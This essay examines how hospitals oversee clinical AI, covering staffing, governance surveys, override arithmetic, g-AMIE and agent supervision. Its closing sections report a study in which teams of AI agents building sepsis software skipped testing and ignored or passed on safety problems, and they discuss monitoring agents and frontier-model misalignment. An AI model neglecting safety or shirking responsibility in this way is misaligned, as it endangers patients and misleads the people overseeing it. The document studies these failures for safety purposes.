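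In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were always right for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. The second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people who went first. But once the marks stopped, they found 3.1 of the 9 letters, about as many as the 3.2 found by people working alone. With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

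Conditions on a ward look more like those that encourage loafing. Cymek describes earlier experiments in a simulated chemical plant in which second checkers had several tasks at once and could see the results of a very reliable partner. They cut their effort substantially. In a study of document checking, the second reader missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader but not after a less reliable one. A busy nurse who receives only alerts that a specialist has approved is in much the same position, and she may check them less carefully if the specialist is better.

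It may therefore matter who goes first. In Cymek's experiment, people whose marks would go to a partner searched at least as hard as those working alone. A doctor who records her decision before a specialist reviews it would have a similar reason to take care. This could work for a scan report that nobody will act on until the next day, but not for an urgent sepsis alert, because the review would come too late to change the treatment.

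None of these experiments took place in a hospital, and most participants in Cymek's were students. The experiments are better evidence that users can check less carefully than of how much less carefully hospital staff would check. A hospital could measure this by planting a few harmless errors in a training version of the tool before and after a specialist starts, and comparing how many of them users catch.

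### Who oversees AI in hospitals now?

Most American hospitals that use AI say that someone is responsible for evaluating it. ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy, published survey results in September 2025 on hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024. They could name more than one responsible group:

| Who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
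| A committee or task force for predictive AI | 66% |
| Heads of departments or divisions | 60% |
| A committee for clinical decision support | 56% |
| A designated senior executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

About three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group, and a quarter named four. ASTP compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. That works if each group has a separate job, but if four groups share one job, each may assume that another is doing it, like the pairs who monitored the automated system.

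Committees seem to have become more common since then. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* cites a December 2025 CHIME Foundation survey in which 84% of healthcare organisations had an AI governance committee. Chief information officers sat on 63% of the committees and chief medical information officers on 45%. The two surveys covered different organisations, so the rise from 66% to 84% may not be real. Neither includes figures for how many hours anyone spends on the work. A committee that meets once a month can approve tools and read reports, but someone else has to write them.

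Testing is less common than having a committee. In ASTP's figures, 71% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, and 57% had done so for bias. After putting the models into use, 58% monitored all or most of them. These figures are self-reported, and the survey didn't measure how thorough the tests were. The share testing all or most models for bias rose from 44% a year earlier, which is encouraging. But respondents at 18% of hospitals did not know whether their hospital monitored its models in use, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

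The amount of AI to oversee has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of American hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals with at least one of the 16 uses in the survey had an average of 9.4. The most common was the AI scribe, used at 73% of hospitals. A scribe writes a note for every visit, and each note takes much longer than two minutes to check properly, so few hospitals could afford to have specialists read them all.

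Staff who oversee AI tools describe the oversight as patchy. Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025), in *The 'Wild West' of Medicine*, interviewed 22 people, most of them clinicians, about AI in American and British radiology. Nearly all agreed that the clinician using a tool is responsible for what happens to the patient, but they were unsure who should monitor the tool itself. Some clinicians had volunteered to take on governance on top of their usual jobs. One American radiologist said a department may suddenly realise it has five tools and isn't really tracking the quality of any of them.

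Nearly all of the American interviewees worked at academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise than other hospitals. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* also reports that governance varies widely among such centres, from well-defined procedures to arrangements that depend on personal relationships. Arrangements of the latter kind may end if a volunteer leaves.

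### Can a small hospital afford this?

Small and independent hospitals use less AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system. ASTP also found that small and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally. Their lower use of AI won't protect them from its errors for long. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, but Richwine and colleagues found no such gap for generative AI.

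Vetting burdens these hospitals most because the time it takes depends little on how often they use the tool. A hospital with 20 outputs a day might spend the same 1,000 hours as one with 1,000 outputs, but would prevent only about 36 errors a year. That is 27 hours per error prevented, compared with half an hour in the larger hospital. With the model's numbers, a hospital needs about 100 outputs a day before its own vetting becomes a better use of time than reading every output.

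Vendors' costs are in addition to the hospital's. ArentFox Schiff cites estimates that a digital health start-up should expect to spend $75,000 to $250,000 on basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. A hospital that buys the product still has to find out whether it works on local patients. At $100 an hour, which is also a guess, the 1,000 hours would add $100,000 a year.

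A small hospital with the money may still have too few patients to evaluate a model. About 3.3% of stays in the Boston sepsis study involved sepsis. At that rate, a hospital with 800 stays a year would see about 26 cases. If the model flagged 16 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The hospital would need several years of data to tell a good model from a poor one, and the vendor would probably have changed the model by then.

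Reading every output is also inefficient at this scale. Reviewing twenty outputs takes only 40 minutes a day, but they can arrive at any hour, so the hospital would have to employ five people to do it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) advises hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight early. A hospital with a handful of doctors and one IT manager might need outside help to do that.

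### Sharing specialists between hospitals

Hospitals could share the work through a regional service. Twenty hospitals with 20 outputs a day each would produce about 13 hours of reviewing a day. With one person on duty around the clock, the same five employees could probably handle all of it except at the busiest times. Hospitals using the same tool could also split the cost of vetting it. Many already use the same tools, since 80% of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their electronic records.

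Pooling patients would solve part of the data problem. Twenty hospitals would have about 520 sepsis cases a year, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 4 percentage points. But that rate would be an average for the whole group, and it could barely change if the tool failed at one hospital because its laboratory recorded results differently. The service would also have to check each hospital separately and watch for quicker signs of trouble, such as a sudden change in the number of alerts.

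The people Ganesh and colleagues interviewed wanted both centralised monitoring and checks suited to local patients. Central funding alone isn't enough, as Britain's experience shows. The government paid for stroke-detection AI in English hospitals in 2020 and later set up a wider fund for diagnostic AI, but each hospital adopted and governed the tools with whatever resources it had. One British radiologist worried that some hospitals were doing this in a "slightly dodgy" way because they lacked the infrastructure to do it well. A regional service would need money for its staff as well as for the software.

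Large hospital systems already share specialists in this way, as Kaiser does with the off-site nurses who cover its 21 hospitals. Independent hospitals would find it harder because they have no common employer. They might use different record systems, and each would have to agree to send patient data to the service. A regional specialist could recommend that a hospital suspend a tool, but the hospital could ignore her unless a contract gave her the power to suspend it herself.

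Each hospital would also have to keep some oversight on site. The regional specialist can't see a catheter below a patient's collarbone, and a nurse who finds one needs to know whom to call. Someone at the hospital must be able to switch the tool off at night if the service finds a fault, and know how the ward will manage without it until morning.

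## What changes when the AI outperforms its overseers or acts on its own?

In the staffing model, a reviewer's mistaken objections only wasted time, because someone looked into each one before changing anything. But if the reviewer has the final say, a mistaken objection turns a correct output into a wrong one. As the AI becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil, so past some level of accuracy her review will do more harm than good.

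### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share s of its wrong outputs and wrongly changes a share f of its right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × s

Review raises accuracy only if s / f is greater than a / (1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, s is the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong output, and f is the chance that she spoils a right one. If the AI is right 90% of the time, s must be more than 9 times f. At 99%, s must be more than 99 times f. The table uses invented numbers, with 10,000 outputs and a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 1% of the right answers.

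| AI's accuracy | Errors without review | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 590 |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 5 | 100 | 105 |

University of Pennsylvania bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel told Southwick in an interview (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026) that doctors correcting an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. Emanuel had just made the argument at length in the medical journal JAMA, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the four predict that AI could be ready to work without a doctor in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, and that keeping doctors there to correct it will probably make it less accurate.

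They give two reasons, one for each rate in the formula. People often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, which raises f. This "algorithm aversion" is strongest among highly trained experts. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose skill at the task, which lowers s. Researchers have already found this loss among endoscopists who used AI in colonoscopies.

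The arithmetic counts all errors equally, though some do far more harm than others. A reviewer who stops one fatal dose and orders five needless blood tests makes the outputs less accurate but leaves the patients better off. The arithmetic also uses a fixed rate for how often a reviewer changes a right answer to a wrong one. A nurse who intervenes only when she sees something like a dialysis catheter would very rarely do that.

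### Has this already happened?

The essay relies heavily on two reviews of earlier research. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, found that pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. The second result supports a weaker conclusion than the essay's, because if the pair only matches the AI, the doctor adds cost without improving accuracy but doesn't make care worse.

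Other research is mixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that clinician and model together did not always beat the model alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* covers a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in The Lancet Digital Health, in which doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

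In a trial reported in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors using it scored 76%. The doctors could consult the model, which is a different job from checking a finished answer. They may also have used it badly. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model before. Some of the 16-point gap could therefore disappear with practice.

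Several of the essay's other comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Google's AMIE, a language model system that interviews patients, took histories far better than doctors did, but the patients were actors. In a 2023 randomised trial that the essay also cites, patients with diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose doctors adjusted it. The trial involved real care, but adjusting a dose step by step towards a measured target is a much narrower task than diagnosis.

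The models in these studies are old, which strengthens the essay's case, since their successors are much stronger. But Emanuel and his co-authors apply this point selectively. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on results from GPT-4 themselves.

Two of the four also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic, and his father Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. The physician Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's claim plausible, replies that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. The Khoslas' interest is complicated, because in another article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod discloses an investment in a start-up his son co-founded, where doctors supervise AI assistants.

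### Who supplies the facts?

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) accepts that AI given a curated set of facts will often beat doctors, and that doctors may then get in the way. He had doubted that AI could get those facts from patients. In an Oxford study he cited, laypeople who consulted AI about a case reached much worse diagnoses than AI that received the case in writing. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople weren't the patients. One layperson read that a patient had the worst headache of her life but told the AI about a "bad headache", which a real patient would have been unlikely to do.

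A comment under Prasad's article extends the objection. It argues that in most studies where AI does better, a human expert has already assembled the case, checked it and removed contradictions, so a doctor who reviews the answer has nothing to correct. On a ward, the doctor may be the only one trying to establish whether the record is accurate. The commenter mentions a live record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

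Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence against this objection is a study by Zeltzer of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors who could see the AI's recommendations then saw the patients and made their own, which were worse on average. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses what appears to be the same study and lists its limits. The visits were virtual urgent care, mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low, and the physicians who judged the recommendations were not blinded.

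A doctor on a video call can't press on an abdomen or notice a catheter under a gown, so the study removed much of what a frontline user normally contributes. Its result is still the most relevant one for the growing share of care that happens online.

Better clinical decisions may not produce better health. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The kidney trials had a similar problem. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, wrote on X that the claim that AI outperforms doctors "remains unproven" because the studies weren't done in real-world medicine. Emanuel largely agrees that real-world evidence is lacking, and blames missing rules for regulation,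 liability and payment, without which few hospitals will run the trials.

Other doctors object that diagnosis and treatment are only part of the job. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said that doctors should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. This strongly suggests that doctors would be hard to remove, but it is poor evidence that their final authority makes patients safer. Whyte may be right that patients want a human with them, but that person could comfort and advise them without the power to change the AI's answer.

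### Does the argument count against specialists too?

The formula applies to anyone who can change an individual output. An off-site nurse who holds back a true sepsis alert spoils a right answer, just as a ward nurse does by ignoring it. Greater skill helps, but the standard rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, a specialist who corrects nine in ten of its errors must spoil fewer than one in 1,100 of its right answers to do more good than harm.

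A specialist who reads only the record may be in a worse position than the nurse. Both are less accurate than the AI on average, but the nurse sometimes knows something that the AI doesn't. If she overrides the AI only in those cases, she can improve on its decisions even when it is much more accurate than she is overall. A specialist with the same information as the AI has to reason better than it does, which becomes less likely with each new model. The history of chess, which the essay cites as a precedent, fits this pattern. Humans and computers can both see the whole board, and by 2017 computers playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers.

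The argument is much weaker against system-level oversight, because a specialist who tests a tool against patients' outcomes isn't replacing its answers with her own. She can also work out which cases are worth reviewing. Suppose the 99% accurate AI in the table is only 80% accurate for dialysis patients, who account for 200 of the 10,000 cases. If the same reviewer checks only those cases, total errors fall from 100 to about 82, whereas checking all 10,000 raises them to 149.

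If the hospital keeps each original output alongside the reviewer's version, as the Dutch police could have done, the specialist can measure s and f directly. If doctors spoil more answers than they fix, the hospital could limit which cases they review, or let them object to an output but not overrule it.

### Price's alternative: test alone, then audit

According to The Regulatory Review, Nicholson Price wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to test some tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, to show how the AI performs when nobody qualified is there to correct it. The FDA would require developers to evaluate use under these conditions when they apply for approval. Once a tool is on the market, experts would audit random samples of its work.

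This would mainly help places with nobody to do the checking, like the clinic without an ophthalmologist in Price's example. Patients there may otherwise get no eye test, so the AI doesn't have to match a specialist to be worth using. A hospital with its own ophthalmologists should demand more of the AI.

If experts check 600 random outputs from a tool and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 0.5%. At ten minutes per output, this takes 100 hours, so one person could do it every month. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 error-free outputs, or 5,000 hours. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find rare fatal mistakes, and they happen after the patient has acted on the advice.

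When auditors disagree with an AI that usually outperforms them, they need a way to tell which judgment is right. They can check some outputs against a later test result, such as a biopsy or blood culture. A treatment plan may have no such test, and the hospital would have to ask several experts to judge it without telling them whether a doctor or the AI wrote it. Even then, the experts may penalise an unfamiliar plan that would have worked.

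Price also argues in his 2026 article on monitoring that hospitals should share successes as well as errors. Currently, a hospital that finds a tool is safe to use without review for one group of patients has no obvious way to tell other hospitals. Sharing such results would save small hospitals from auditing thousands of outputs themselves.

### When oversight becomes the doctor's whole job

Google researchers have tested a middle course, in which the AI talks to the patient and a doctor reviews its work later. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, short for guardrailed AMIE. It works as follows:

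1. One part of the system interviews the patient by text about symptoms and medical history. It forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks further questions to choose between them.
2. A second part checks every reply before the patient sees it and removes any individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis or a suggested drug.
3. A third part writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
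4. A primary care doctor reads all this on a screen that the researchers call the clinician cockpit, beside the full transcript. She can edit any part of the note.
5. She either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until she has decided.

The researchers tested it on 60 scenarios with actors as patients. They randomly assigned the interviews to g-AMIE, to a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or to doctors with less than five years of independent practice. All three worked under the same restrictions and sent their notes to more experienced doctors for review. Independent physicians rated the results.

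g-AMIE did better than both human groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing a diagnosis and plan, and the decisions that came out of the review were better too. The reviewing doctors also preferred working with it. They spent less time on each case than doctors had spent on whole consultations in earlier research.

Every group had a reviewing doctor, so the randomised comparison shows that g-AMIE gave the reviewer better material. It can't show whether her review improved g-AMIE's plan or made it worse, the question Emanuel and his co-authors raise. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up doesn't match normal practice and probably understates what clinicians can do. Doctors aren't used to interviewing a patient by text while avoiding any hint of a diagnosis. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed the doctors on many measures, perhaps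 because they were more familiar with this kind of interview.

The reviewer in this arrangement is neither a frontline user nor quite a specialist intermediary. The AI does the frontline work, and her main job is to check it, so she has time that a busy ward doctor lacks. She also has more authority, because nothing reaches the patient without her approval, much as a drug can't leave the pharmacy without a pharmacist's. But she has never met the patient. One real AI-written note that the researchers reproduce failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care. To notice that omission, a reviewer has to think about the case herself instead of checking that the note reads well.

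Adam Rodman, one of the g-AMIE researchers, later wrote the commentary covered by UVA Research News with Andrew Parsons. They argue that a clinician's accountability is real only if she "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". They add that a doctor who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve the relationship if things go badly. A doctor who approves a stranger's plan every few minutes might meet neither condition, even if her name is on each plan. A clinic could help by limiting how many cases she reviews in a day and having her do the follow-up consultations.

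### Overseeing agents

g-AMIE stops and waits after one piece of work. An AI agent carries out many steps towards a goal and chooses most of them itself. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* gives the example of a chatbot from the company Doctronic that handles prescription renewals, and notes that such tools don't rely on a human who, at least in theory, checks each output.

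If an agent had to ask permission before every step, it would spend most of its time waiting, and the approvers would soon stop reading the requests because nearly every one would be fine. Suppose a hospital agent manages 50 patients a day and takes 200 steps for each, such as reading a result, sending a message or changing an order. At 30 seconds per approval, the 10,000 daily approvals would take 83 hours, which is full-time work for about 12 people.

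Approving steps separately can also miss the error. An agent might stop a patient's blood thinner before an operation and later postpone the operation by three weeks. Each step is sensible on its own, so a person reviewing them separately could easily approve both, leaving the patient at risk of a stroke because no step restarted the drug.

A specialist could instead set limits in advance and watch the agent's behaviour as a whole. She might:

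- require approval only for steps that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as stopping a blood thinner
- read a random sample of complete cases from start to finish
- track how often the agent cancels drugs, contacts doctors or tries to do something it isn't allowed to do
- compare its patients' outcomes with those of similar patients
- practise stopping it, so that the ward knows which half-finished tasks to take over

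Some agents also change how they work without a human editing them. A lawyer interviewed in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026) says that an agent the FDA approved in January might behave differently by July. The article describes a sepsis algorithm that advises fluids for a patient whose kidneys have failed, the same danger that Adam Hart recognised. Staff can learn to work around a consistent error, but if the agent keeps changing, they may be guarding against one it no longer makes. The specialist would therefore need the power to freeze a version until she has tested the next one.

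She would also have to test the whole system, because components that work well separately can work poorly together. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford study in which combining the best individual agents reduced diagnostic accuracy from 77.4% to 67.7%.

AI developers already monitor their own agents centrally. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), OpenAI describes monitoring every evaluation of its most capable models and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These monitors resemble Kaiser Permanente's off-site nurses more than a doctor approving each order, but they watch the AI instead of the patients. A hospital can't see inside a vendor's training runs, so it would have to rely on the vendor to monitor them, while keeping its own record of what the agent did on its wards. The vendor also has a commercial reason to conclude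 that its agent is safe.

### Can AI help the overseers?

No specialist could read 10,000 steps a day, and some of an agent's work may be too complicated for her to follow. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, if models write millions of lines of code that people can't parse, it becomes very hard to tell whether the models are doing what people intended. Other AI systems could do some of the checking. Basile Njei, a Yale physician quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, suggests "verifier agents" that would continually test the models in use.

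Adding more agents doesn't guarantee that one of them will take responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching the 27 needed to meet the safety goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

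The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, one as project manager and eight as programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the software. They often didn't test the finished system on patient data, and if they found a problem, they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else.

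Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety or requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. Only combining a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked reliably for all five.

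Human organisations have similar trouble when several groups share one job, and the result supports giving a named person both the duty and the power to fix things. This evidence is only suggestive, because copies of one model don't have careers to protect or professional rivals. The safety lead was also one of the programmers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outside specialist would have done better than an insider. And the team could always catch more sepsis by treating more people, so the lead changed how the team balanced lives against money rather than making its predictions more accurate.

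AI assistants may be weakest where an overseer most needs a second opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge plans for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would pick it 77% of the time.

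With only 92 pairs, the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The test also measures agreement with experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where the researchers also posted *TASTE*, objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Experts also disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs that seemed clearest to them, so a hospital shouldn't expect two specialists to agree on whether an agent's plan for a complicated patient was wise.

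Judging a research proposal is very different from checking a fact, so a model that does poorly on this test could still be a useful assistant. It could search every agent's log for dialysis patients due to receive large volumes of fluid, and pass those cases to a specialist before anyone starts the infusion. The hospital could plant a few such orders in a test copy of the records to see how many the assistant misses.
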